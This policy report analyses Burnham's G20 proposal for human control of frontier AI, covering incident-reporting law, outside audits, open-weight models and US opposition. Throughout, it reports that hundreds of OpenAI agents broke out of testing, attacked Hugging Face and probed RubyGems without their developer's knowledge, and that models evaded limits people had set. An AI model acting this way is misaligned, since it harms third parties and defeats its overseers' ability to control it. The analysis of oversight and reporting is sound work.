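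The European threshold is lower but less clear. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in but filed no formal report on an earlier incident in May, when its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv after independent researchers made the RubyGems incident public in September. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a flaw. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. In practice, OpenAI first judged whether the incident needed reporting, and the AI Office had no formal report against which to check that judgement.

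Another gap is models still in testing, which the AI Act may not cover at all, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin points out that the reporting rules may not apply to the unreleased model behind most of the July attack. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI did have to report the July incident but that companies may not have to report similar ones in future. California does better here. Its reporting form includes a question on whether an incident involved a model in internal use, and large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from such use, normally every three months, according to the submission page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But the law covers few companies. In January 2026,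 LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and only OpenAI as a large one.

Burnham wants both governments and the public to learn about the risks. California's incident reports are exempt from its public records law. CalMatters (2025) reported that legislators and the governor can receive them, possibly with trade secrets removed. From 2027, the state is to publish an anonymised annual summary. That falls short of Burnham's wording, though some secrecy is reasonable when a report explains how someone broke into a system.

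The public may also need more than one report. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026), which covered the first announcement, described a single agent. The count of 700 came five weeks later. The EU's four-weekly updates suit this better than California's optional amendment. When Burnham spoke, MPs could not take for granted that Britain had reporting requirements of its own. In September, the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, had asked Narayan which requirements applied, in the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026).

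### Independent experts, perhaps inside the laboratories

Burnham told MPs that the experts would check whether developers manage risks "effectively". The written version of this guardrail drops that word, along with the idea of placing experts inside laboratories. Under either version, a developer would have to let outsiders test its models, read internal records and talk to staff. Refusing them entry would be a breach. It is less clear whether a company could choose its own experts, limit what they examine or delete parts of what they write.

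*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) already requires some outside checking. It commits companies to using qualified independent evaluators unless their model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they search for an evaluator and cannot find one. California's duty is lighter. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that developers' published safety frameworks must "include independent assessments", but the explainer on SB 53 describes only a duty to summarise what role third parties played. A company that used none could comply with that part of the law by saying so.

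The Hugging Face incident let outsiders briefly try working inside a laboratory. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 records of agents at work, including the agents' reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that, apart from the redactions it notes, OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Much of what the public knows about the agents' motives comes from this work, which outsiders could not have done from public information.

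But OpenAI had asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters report published by CNA, describes how outside researchers found in September that the agents had been looking for weaknesses as early as May. The investigators had done the job they were given, but it did not cover May. Experts who could choose their own period would have had a better chance of finding the earlier activity.

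Placing experts inside companies permanently would help with this, because they could follow a problem as it developed. But people who work beside a company's staff for years, and need its goodwill to do their work, may become reluctant to embarrass it. An expert whose salary and access come from a government would face less of that pressure. Burnham's offer of the AISI's help could lead to such an arrangement if companies accepted it.

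### AI for good, out of the hands of bad actors

The last guardrail changes most between the two versions. In the written version, AI is "built for science and medicine and kept out of the hands of bad actors". Taken literally, this would exclude AI for video games and most office software, so it is better read as a hope. Burnham told MPs that developers should work out how to "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors", which is closer to an instruction.

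To follow this guardrail, a developer would have to know who its customers are, watch for misuse and protect its models from theft. Knowingly supplying a criminal gang would be a clear breach. But Burnham did not define a bad actor, and G20 governments would not agree on a list. A developer also can't always identify a bad actor from a request, because a bank's security team and a gang trying to rob the bank may both ask a model to find weaknesses in the same software.

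Of the four guardrails, this one would have helped least in July. No bad actor was involved, and OpenAI ran its tests for a good reason, to learn how dangerous its models were before deciding on safeguards. The incident is still relevant because of the skills the models showed. OpenAI expects many other companies' models to be comparably capable soon, including some that anyone can download, and the person running one of those may want it to attack.

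### Is the principle too vague to bind anyone?

A government could sign a declaration that humans must always retain control without changing anything at home. It could say that its companies were already in control, and the companies would probably agree. OpenAI could have said so in good faith in June. Burnham attached no definition or penalty to the principle, so a critic may reasonably ask what signatories would do differently.

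However, broad duties can be made precise later. The EU began with a law that required companies to report "without undue delay", and the Code then set the number of days. The AISI's standards, due before the Miami summit, could do the same for control, such as by specifying which tests need live monitoring and how quickly someone must be able to halt them. A broad principle is also enough to settle the clearest cases. Under any reading, "humans must always retain control" rules out 700 agents attacking another company without their developer's knowledge.

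Less clear cases are harder, and the EU's experience with them counts against Burnham. The EU has exact deadlines but a vague threshold for a serious incident, and OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in but left out RubyGems. When a rule is vague, the company it applies to gets to interpret it first. As worded on 30 November, the principle binds nobody. It could bind developers if governments agreed on a threshold for incidents and on who may order a system to stop, but they are most likely to disagree on those two points.

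### Can anyone control an open-weight model after release?

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run or alter it. The developer cannot see what people do with their copies or recall them, and someone with the right skills can retrain a copy to remove its safety training. A requirement that control last "always" might seem to rule out publishing such a model. The written guardrails do not mention open-weight models.

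Publishing an open model need not immediately breach the principle of human control, because every copy runs on somebody's computer, and that person can direct it and turn it off. This offers little protection if the person is careless or a criminal. Websites that host models and companies that rent out computing power can refuse to host or run dangerous ones, which would stop some users, but not those with their own machines.

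A better answer is to apply the principle before release, while the developer still controls the only copy. A developer could freely publish a small translation model, which does little harm however many people copy it. A model able to do what OpenAI's agents did in July would need much stronger evidence of safety, because the developer could not recall it if problems were discovered later. Testers would have to consider both how the model behaved when they received it and what it could do after others had altered it.

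This would preserve the principle, but some developers and governments would refuse to accept it because some models could never be published, or not until defences had improved. One country that allowed publication would also undo the restraint of all the others. Burnham's spoken wish to keep models with "good actors" is even harder to reconcile with open release, because publishing a model makes it available to everyone.

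### Do the companies accept the guardrails?

No leading developer is known to have endorsed the four guardrails as a set. OpenAI came close to endorsing the control principle in August, three months before Burnham's call, when it wrote that companies must ensure their systems "always remain under meaningful human control". Burnham's wording is nearly the same but lacks "meaningful", which could exclude approval given as a formality or could excuse lapses the company considers minor. OpenAI made some sacrifices to support the principle. In the same post, it said that it had paused part of the training of its latest models and that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold.

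The companies have also accepted parts of the agenda in general terms. According to Euractiv, the heads of leading laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed in September to do more on safety after Anthropic's chief executive called for coordination. Six companies have separately promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors. These commitments overlap with Burnham's guardrails, but they do not require a company to accept his version of control or let a foreign government's experts into its offices.

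Byrne raised the hardest case when he asked Burnham about the evidence that Anthropic had redacted from METR's study of how AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could fairly argue that it had broken none of the guardrails as they are written. Independent experts had seen the evidence and published their conclusions, and the transparency guardrail is a promise to give the public information about risks, which need not include research methods that rivals could copy.

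It is weaker as an account of what a government needs, since ministers would still have to take METR's word. Anthropic could give the full text to the AISI in confidence, which would protect its methods from competitors and let officials check the reasoning. The guardrails do not require this, and they do not specify who should decide whether a redaction is justified, a decision Anthropic made in METR's study.

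## How could the G20 turn the call into an agreement?

The G20 cannot make law. It has no founding treaty, and nothing its leaders sign at a summit legally binds them. For the Manchester Compact to change what an AI company does, governments would have to agree on a text and then act on it through their own laws, regulators and contracts.

### How the G20 reaches a decision

The member that holds the G20 presidency sets the group's agenda for the year. When the United States took over on 1 December 2025, it chose lighter regulation, affordable energy and new technologies as its themes, according to the Stimson Center's *G20 and Global Governance Innovation E-Consultation* (2026). When Britain holds the presidency, it can put AI safety at the top of that agenda without anyone's permission.

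The president's officials also write the first drafts. Each leader appoints an envoy, called a sherpa, and the sherpas negotiate for most of the year. Finance ministers and central bank governors work separately, and other ministers meet on subjects the president picks. When the leaders meet, they settle little beyond the sentences their sherpas could not agree on.

G20 members decide by consensus, so a text goes out in the group's name only if nobody blocks it. When innovation ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September 2026, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "we had all 20 countries agree", and called it "an enormous amount of work", according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). The finance ministers had finished their meeting in Asheville the day before, and their text came out as the US Treasury's *G20 Chair's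 Statement* (2026). G20 presidencies often use that form when members have not agreed on every line. It allows a meeting to produce a text without full agreement, but other governments can more easily disown it.

The G20 has no permanent secretariat either. The country holding the presidency runs it with its own civil servants for a year, then hands over to the next country, which for 2028 is South Korea. A compact agreed in Manchester would therefore pass within weeks to a government that had not drafted it, and the G20 employs nobody to check whether members keep their promises.

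### When one large member objects

The G20 has issued declarations before when one member strongly disagreed. In their declaration at the 2017 Hamburg summit, the leaders noted that the United States was leaving the Paris climate agreement and that the other members considered the agreement irreversible. In November 2025 the United States stayed away from the Johannesburg summit and opposed any joint declaration, but the leaders who attended adopted one.

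So one government cannot stop the rest from publishing what they think, but it can make them choose between a text that everyone accepts, which will probably commit them to little, and a stronger text that it does not accept. How much its absence matters depends on the subject. In 2017 the United States produced about a seventh of the world's carbon dioxide, so the other members could still do a lot without it. Frontier AI is far more concentrated, and most of the leading developers are American. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain can lead through the G20 but needs the support of the United States and China, and this concentration is the main reason to agree.

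An objector could also quote *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026), which Britain has already accepted. In it, the Chapel Hill ministers called on members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies. They aimed to rely on each sector's existing rules where possible and to cooperate across borders voluntarily. The principles are not binding, but leaders may formally adopt them in Miami, just as Britain takes over the G20 presidency. Neither the principles nor the ministers' longer joint statement mentions loss of control, incident reports or outside checks on AI developers.

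The ministers did, however, accept new regulation for "novel considerations" that existing law cannot adequately address. A British negotiator could argue that AI building more capable AI is such a case, since no bank or hospital regulator oversees it. The meeting also brought together the two most important governments, the United States and China. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes Lutnick as saying that American and Chinese officials had met there and discussed "how we could work together". But in the same interview he said he saw no reason to ease American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

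### From New York to Manchester

Burnham introduced his plan on 22 September 2026, in his first speech to the United Nations General Assembly. He wanted Britain to be an "honest broker" and work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. He based the offer on Britain's relationships, including its alliance with the United States, ties with the EU, and work with China, India and Brazil. He had also cited the AISI's expertise to reporters before the speech, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*.

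Hours before Burnham spoke, President Trump told the same assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. More than 20 countries were already backing a separate initiative led by Norway and Finland. Britain had not joined it, though Burnham said the G20 plan would bring such efforts together.

Britain would be a more useful broker if both the United States and China thought it impartial, but in the same speech Burnham announced that Britain was developing an AI defence partnership with the United States (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). That may make Washington more willing to listen to him, but it gives Beijing a reason for caution. By 30 November he was also promoting a position of his own. In September he had stressed transparency, access to models and safety in general, but now he put human control first, added the four guardrails and named the agreement he hoped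 for. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) accurately describes the compact as "not an agreed pact".

Next, the AISI has to publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit. No details had appeared by 6 December. Trump announced in 2025 that the summit would take place on 14 and 15 December, so even prompt publication would leave other governments about a week to read them. That is too short for negotiators to agree on anything technical, but it may be long enough for a first discussion, which is all the Prime Minister's Office promised.

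Britain takes over the presidency in Miami, and Burnham will host the leaders in Manchester in November 2027. According to Byrne's transcript, he told MPs he had been advised that "the decisive decisions" would need to be taken in this period. The Straits Times reported that he also accepted that the world could not wait until the Manchester summit to act. The AISI's figures on how quickly AI's hacking skills are growing support that view.

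G20 procedure does not require Burnham to wait. Britain could call ministers together in the spring and publish whatever they agreed. It could also hold an extra leaders' meeting by video, as Saudi Arabia did in March 2020, within weeks of the pandemic reaching most members. Burnham's written statement of 30 November gives no date for either. He did tell MPs about a less formal route, saying that King Charles had been convening work on AI and that a session at the palace would follow.

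### Is the 2009 London summit a good model?

Burnham told the United Nations that after the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on common principles through the G20 and then put them into practice at home. "That is the kind of approach we need now", he added, according to *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026).

Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20, hosted its leaders in London on 2 April 2009, less than seven months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. They promised $1.1 trillion for the International Monetary Fund, other international lenders and trade finance. They also agreed to regulate banks, hedge funds and credit-rating agencies more tightly, and created the Financial Stability Board to coordinate the work.

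The board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, which look for weaknesses in the financial system and agree on what to fix. Specialist committees write the detailed standards, and national authorities put them into their own rules. The board cannot give countries orders, but it publishes reports on which have adopted the standards and which are behind.

Bank capital shows how this worked. Banks had entered the crisis with too little money of their own to absorb losses. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors founded in 1974, wrote a new standard, and G20 leaders endorsed it in Seoul in November 2010. The standard raised the minimum for the best-quality capital from 2% to 4.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets and added a 2.5% buffer. Countries phased in the main requirements over most of the next decade, and some were still working on the last parts in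 the mid-2020s.

Burnham is right that the G20, which has no legal powers, produced rules that changed how banks behave. But it relied on existing institutions. The Financial Stability Board replaced a forum that the G7 had set up in 1999, the Basel Committee had decades of practice, and nearly every member had a regulator that could fine a bank or close it. Inspectors can also check a bank's capital ratio, whereas there is no agreed measure of how well people control an AI system. Few countries have a regulator with powers over frontier developers, and the United States would oppose building new institutions.

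The governments of 2009 also had motives that today's lack. Their economies were shrinking and their citizens were losing jobs, so leaders did not have to persuade one another that the danger was real. Burnham is relying on a forecast that its authors call highly uncertain. Many banks in 2009 also needed public money to survive, which made it hard for them to refuse conditions, whereas AI companies are growing quickly and need no rescue.

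In March, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) had argued in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that rapid progress on governance may become politically possible only in a crisis, once the consequences of inaction are too serious. In their view, the United States and China put national advantage ahead of cooperation, and other countries are struggling to close a widening gap in AI capacity. They advised governments and companies to prepare for an AI crisis and to plan how to use its aftermath to get countries to cooperate.

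This is hard to accept as a plan for loss of control. Governments could repair the financial system in 2009 because its failure left them in charge. If people lost control of a very capable AI system, they might not get the chance to repair the damage. But a smaller crisis is also possible, and in that case the advice of Wilkinson and colleagues supports Burnham's effort even if it falls short in 2027. Leaders who wanted to act quickly after a serious accident would do better with a draft their officials had already debated. Brown's colleagues had something similar in 2009, since they could enlarge an existing forum instead of creating one.

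### What kind of agreement could Burnham get?

| Outcome | Who has to agree | What would give it effect |
|---|---|---|
| A line in the leaders' declaration | Every member, or all but a named exception | Reputation, unless members legislate |
| Shared technical standards | Officials and experts from the main AI countries | National rules, or contracts that require the standards |
| A compact among willing countries | Only those that sign | Signatories' own laws and the size of their markets |
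| A convention | Each country that ratifies it | Legal obligations between states |

**A line in the declaration** would be the easiest to get. The G20 adopted non-binding AI principles under Japan's presidency in 2019, drawing on work by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Saudi Arabia's presidency reaffirmed them during the pandemic, and Italy's tied them to labour rights (Bennett School, 2025). G20 ministers acknowledged them again at Chapel Hill in 2026. Such language lasts because it is easy to repeat. A sentence on human control would probably last too, but a reluctant government would press Britain to drop "always" or leave "control" undefined.

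**Shared technical standards** would be more useful, and Britain seems to intend to start with them. According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of an analysis by Politico, Britain's first task in the G20 will be to get agreement on technical standards for developing advanced AI, based on the four guardrails. The Chapel Hill texts help because ministers supported international standards that set a result and leave the method open, and encouraged work on the science of measuring AI. A standard that required a company to halt a test within a certain time, by any means it chose, would fit that approach.

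The same ministers also affirmed that consumers would decide, through competition, which AI models best met their needs. Consumer choice may be enough to deal with a chatbot that writes dull letters, but it does not work for accidents during testing, which customers cannot see and which may harm people who never bought the product.

Companies might accept standards if they helped to write them. At the 2026 G7 summit, AI executives proposed a common framework for setting standards, in which they would share some oversight duties with governments. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues for accepting the offer if governments and civil society join the process and the standards are enforceable. The G20 could not enforce the standards itself, so national governments would have to. Britain is not well placed to set an example. According to Business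 Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), it plans to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law.

**A compact among willing countries** would avoid the need for consensus. Enikos calls this a "coalition of the willing", meaning that governments which want stronger commitments go ahead without the rest. The United States has itself supplied a model. G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), published at Chapel Hill, is a short pledge about training workers, with a blank for the signatory's name. The ministers intended it mainly for companies, universities and research institutions, and everything in it is voluntary. Britain could use the same format for the four guardrails, with one version for governments and another for developers, and anyone who objected could decline to sign instead of vetoing it.

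The case for going ahead without Washington is that rules shape markets. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* argues that a country can have the best models and still lose influence if others agree on the norms. A company that wants customers in thirty countries has a strong reason to follow those countries' common rules, wherever it is based.

But this pressure works only on products, and the danger that worried Burnham most could arise inside a laboratory, when a company uses an unreleased model to build the next one. Governments that control only the sale of finished models could keep the new model out of their markets, but they could not stop the company from building it or even be sure of hearing about it. Requiring outside checks during development as a condition of sale would give them more control, though a company might decide that it could do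 without some of those markets. A compact without the United States and China could still help its members share incident reports and test models together, but it could not guarantee that humans keep control.

It might also deepen an existing split. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, warn that competing systems led by the G7 and by China could divide technical standards, and that new international mechanisms could lack substance. Twenty-nine countries, not including the United States, signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to found a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). A British-led group mainly of rich democracies could look like a rival bloc. Burnham could reduce that risk by including countries such as India and Brazil from the start and leaving the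 text open for others to sign later.

**A convention** would be the strongest outcome, but the G20 could not produce one by itself. Its leaders could at most ask their governments to begin negotiations, at the United Nations or at a separate conference. Each country would then have to ratify the result, which in the United States requires approval by two-thirds of the senators voting. Sir Ed Davey, who leads Britain's Liberal Democrats, called in September for a treaty to pause work on superintelligent AI and for an international safety agency, but Burnham has not asked for either. Negotiators would also have to define control precisely enough for a court or an inspector to recognise a breach, which could easily take longer than Britain's year as G20 president.

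## How has the United States responded?

As far as press coverage shows, neither the White House, the State Department nor any leading member of Congress had publicly answered Burnham's call by 6 December. ABC News contrasted Burnham's warning with President Trump's earlier statements but quoted no American official reacting to it. The administration's known views on a global agreement therefore all date from before 30 November, before Burnham had announced the four guardrails or the Manchester Compact.

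The lack of a US response may mean little, because only a week has passed and the United States could still respond when it hosts the other G20 leaders in Miami in mid-December. But the US government has so far neither accepted nor rejected Burnham's call, and American companies are the ones he most needs an agreement to bind.

### What the administration said before the call

The administration had opposed international rules on AI since at least February 2025, when Vice-President JD Vance warned a summit in Paris against paralysing the technology with regulation and the United States declined to sign the summit's statement. A year later, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said at a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to New India Abroad's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance*.

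The administration stated a narrower position on 1 September 2026, as G20 innovation ministers gathered in North Carolina. A White House official told Reuters that Washington would press members "not to set up new regulatory organizations" to oversee AI development. Stan (2026) called this argument procedural in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, because the administration opposed bodies that could write rules and did not propose rules of its own.

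The ministers largely agreed. In the Carolina Principles, they called on G20 members to avoid creating new AI regulators and to consider the downsides of delaying a useful product, The Star reported. They also favoured rules aimed at demonstrated harms over rules aimed at hypothetical risks, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*. This second position may trouble Burnham more. He has not asked for a new international body, but his main worry, that AI will improve itself faster than people can oversee it, is still a forecast that an American negotiator could call hypothetical. Burnham's best answer would be the July break-in at Hugging Face, a demonstrated harm that involved AI agents acting without their developer's knowledge.

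On 13 September, the day after Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged the industry to slow down, reporters at a golf tournament in Ireland asked Trump whether he agreed. He said that "whoever wins AI wins", and blamed the warnings on "negative forces" that he did not identify, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report. He accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no specifics. In a social media post the same month, he wrote that the only control or "guardrails" AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

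On 22 September, hours before Burnham addressed the United Nations, Trump told the same assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control". He said his government would encourage the technology, "not rein it in", and would watch it closely through the Department of Justice, according to Hits Radio. Trump was rejecting control by other countries but left room for some control by his own government.

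### The accord of 29 September

A week later, Trump and the heads of six leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

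"Super intelligence" here means AI of every kind. On the day of the signing, Trump told federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence". Negotiators will have to be careful with the term, because the British MPs who want to ban superintelligent AI use it only for systems that surpass people.

People disagree about how much the accord changes. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force. Even as a voluntary agreement, it is very different from Trump's post about a strong and smart president, because it is based on the idea that companies need someone to check their work.

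The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* attributes a change of mind within the administration partly to evidence that advanced models were getting around limits people had set. It also attributes the change partly to disputes over the role of private companies, including Anthropic's attempt to restrict how the Defense Department used its models.

### How the accord compares with the four guardrails

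The accord comes fairly close to Burnham's position on control. Its signatories promise internal controls and protections against "unintended system access", which would presumably cover agents that break out of a test, as OpenAI's did in July. Internal controls that let staff halt a test would also help people "step in", as Burnham's guardrail requires. But the accord's main terms are about how a company organises its oversight, and a company could have procedures, audits and an attentive board and still be unable to stop a model in time.

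Burnham's guardrail and the accord differ most on transparency. The guardrail includes a duty to inform the public, which is not among the accord's main terms, and an auditor's report to a company's board may never be made public.

The administration has been secretive about its own checks too. In August it finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, which may give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Axios (2026) reported in early September that the White House did not plan to publish it, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed that it had not done so. Parts of such a framework may need to stay secret, since a developer could use a list of the tests to train its model to pass them. But that is a weak reason to withhold the rest, such as who decides whether a model is ready and what happens if officials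 object.

**Independent verification.** For his third guardrail, Burnham wants experts who can check a developer independently. The companies have promised to hire outside auditors, but an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to please it. Financial auditing has the same problem. After the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor had approved misleading accounts, Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Trump's ten-person board could do similar work for AI, but only if it has the power to reject a poor audit.

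The American government also tests models itself, through the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISSI receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the AISI's budget. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, revealed that officials at the centre, which is supposed to be independent, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Testers who report to the president's staff know that he might not welcome a finding that the leading American model is unsafe, because he has staked his policy on winning a race. This does not necessarily mean that anyone has altered a finding.

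Sam Altman confirmed to Axios that the administration had reviewed OpenAI's Astra model before release. He said the process was voluntary, but "we of course did it." A company that depends on the government's goodwill may find it hard to refuse a review, so the lack of a legal duty matters less for the largest developers than it seems to. It matters more for a company that cares little what the White House thinks, or if a president stops requesting reviews.

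**AI as a force for good.** Trump and Burnham both promote AI as a source of growth. The accord also includes cyber-security measures, which should help prevent the theft of models. They may disagree about who counts as a "bad actor". The Trump administration restricts sales of advanced chips to China and would probably want the term to cover some Chinese organisations. Burnham needs China's signature, so he has good reason to leave the term vague.

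The accord and the testing framework give Burnham something to build on for control and verification, but very little for transparency. They are not binding, and they apply to six companies, all American.

### The case against a global agreement

The administration's argument combines three claims, and it is stronger than Trump's posts suggest.

The most important worry is about China. If American companies slowed down to follow international rules, Chinese companies might sign the same rules and ignore them. Nobody can yet check reliably what happens inside a Chinese laboratory, so the rules would hold back only the companies that obeyed them. A Chinese company could then build the most capable systems first, and the Chinese government would have more say than any democracy over how people use and control them. On this view, an American lead is itself a safety measure. Trump made a similar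 argument in Ireland, saying that winning would help to deal with the risks. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House of Representatives, said that AI needed "some guardrails, some safety measures" but that losing the lead to China would threaten national security.

Another argument against creating a new AI regulator is that existing law already applies. Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses AI, and courts, prosecutors and sector regulators already have powers over banks, hospitals and carmakers that use it. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI from outside the government, told the G20 ministers that there was already "a thicket of laws that apply to AI", according to Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026). A new regulator would have to write rules for a technology that changes every few months. It might well get them wrong, and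 large companies could afford to comply with bad rules more easily than small ones.

The American argument also rests on distrust of international bodies. Kratsios warned in New Delhi against subjecting AI to "bureaucracies and centralised control". Most frontier developers are American, so global rules would fall largely on American companies and workers, while governments with no frontier developers could vote for strict rules with little effect on their own industries. American voters could not remove the officials who enforced the rules.

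### How well does the case hold up?

The argument about China is sound if the danger is that the wrong people will control AI, but much weaker if the danger is that nobody will. Whether a company is in California or Beijing makes little difference if it cannot direct or stop the system it builds. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from the country that was leading the AI race.

Trump said in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China. A country with a lead can also use some of it to check its models without falling behind, though how much depends on the pace of development. If AI keeps speeding up AI research, Burnham's guardrails will mean giving up more progress, and the administration's objection will become harder to answer. This is a reason to seek an agreement early and to include China in it. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, noted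 that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Xi's stated position is not proof that China would comply, but it weakens the assumption that China would refuse to take part.

The claim about existing law holds better for misuse than for accidents. The main federal law against hacking punishes people who knowingly or intentionally break into computers. Nobody at OpenAI intended the July attack, and for days nobody there knew that the company's agents were responsible. Hugging Face might be able to sue for its losses, but only after the damage is done, and no court can order a company to run a monitor that might prevent an accident that hasn't happened yet.

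Some of Trump's officials seem unconvinced that existing powers are enough. While Sacks was telling ministers that he opposed a new regulator, the administration was debating one modelled on FINRA, a private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision and can fine or expel them. Axios also described a struggle between the Commerce Department and the White House technology office over who would lead on AI policy, which a White House spokesperson dismissed as "fake news". The US government may therefore still be undecided, and Burnham's best chance of influencing it could be before it settles on a position.

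The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, objects to the reliance on executive power for a different reason. It argues that the administration has in effect created a licensing system for AI models, and that Congress should set clear rules for when a president may temporarily restrict a model. This is close to Burnham's view that elected governments should shape AI. It also warns that a president who can block a model without published criteria could use that power to punish a company he dislikes as easily as to stop a dangerous system.

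The Manchester Compact would not need a new international body. Governments could accept the same principles and leave the checking to national institutions such as the AISI and CAISSI, which would answer to their own countries' voters. The Carolina Principles encourage governments and industry to work together more closely in vetting new technologies. International warnings can also be useful to Washington. In the same week that the White House official spoke to Reuters, the chair of the Financial Stability Board told G20 finance ministers that cyber risk from AI was the most immediate threat to financial stability, Stan reported.

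The two governments disagree less than their speeches suggest. The administration objects to global control and new regulators, and Burnham has asked for neither. He has asked for openness and outside checks, which the administration has partly accepted at home. They disagree mainly over whether one government may hold another to such promises.

Congress could narrow the gap further. On the day of Burnham's call, Amodei published an essay that listed "five central elements" for AI legislation. Parks (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei renews call for AI guardrails with second public essay* that the issue could come to a head in the next Congress, which Democrats will lead. That Congress will sit during Britain's G20 presidency. A federal law on testing or incident reports would give Burnham much of what he wants from the United States without a compact, but Trump could veto it, and overriding the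 veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

### Why Burnham borrowed the word "guardrails"

Burnham told MPs that he had taken the word "guardrails" from Trump, which seems a strange choice. In September Trump said "We can put guardrails" and then dismissed the people asking for them, and in a post he mocked the word by putting it in quotation marks.

Burnham most likely credited the word "guardrail" to Trump for diplomatic reasons, to make it easier for him to agree later without appearing to give in to a foreign plan. Trump has said he does not want to slow down, and "guardrail" suggests safety without the slowdown implied by "brake" or "pause". Johnson had used the same word, so Burnham was also using the language of Republicans in Congress.

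The risk is that the two leaders will agree only on the word "guardrails". Trump could tell the Miami summit that America has the best guardrails in the world, meaning its president and a voluntary accord, and Burnham would find it awkward to object to a term he had attributed to Trump. Burnham would then have to argue about what the guardrails are, and above all about whether anyone outside the company and the White House can check them.

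### What the defence partnership means for Burnham

On the day of his UN speech, Burnham announced that Britain was developing an AI defence partnership with the United States "to protect our critical national infrastructure", such as power and water supplies. He gave no further detail in the speech, according to Stan. As described, the partnership is about defending against attacks. This relates to keeping AI from bad actors, but does not commit either country to keeping control of its own models.

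Britain's reliance on the United States affects how hard Burnham can push. Britain gets much of its knowledge of frontier AI through American companies, which give the AISI access to their models. Darren Jones, a former Labour cabinet minister, said this special access was part of why the government would want to stay "in lock step with the United States". If an argument over the Manchester Compact damaged relations, Britain could lose help with its defences and perhaps some of the access that makes the AISI worth listening to. Jones still wanted Burnham to join the initiative led by Norway and Finland and offer to broker an agreement with Washington on how to apply it.

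Trade adds to the pressure. In 2025 the two governments signed a Tech Prosperity Deal that included joint AI research and work on common AI standards. Alongside it, American technology companies promised most of a £31 billion investment in Britain. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reported in October that talks on the deal had restarted but remained stuck on Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules. Trump's government has also threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes. Days before Burnham took office, British diplomats sought to reassure Trump officials that he would not target American technology companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026).

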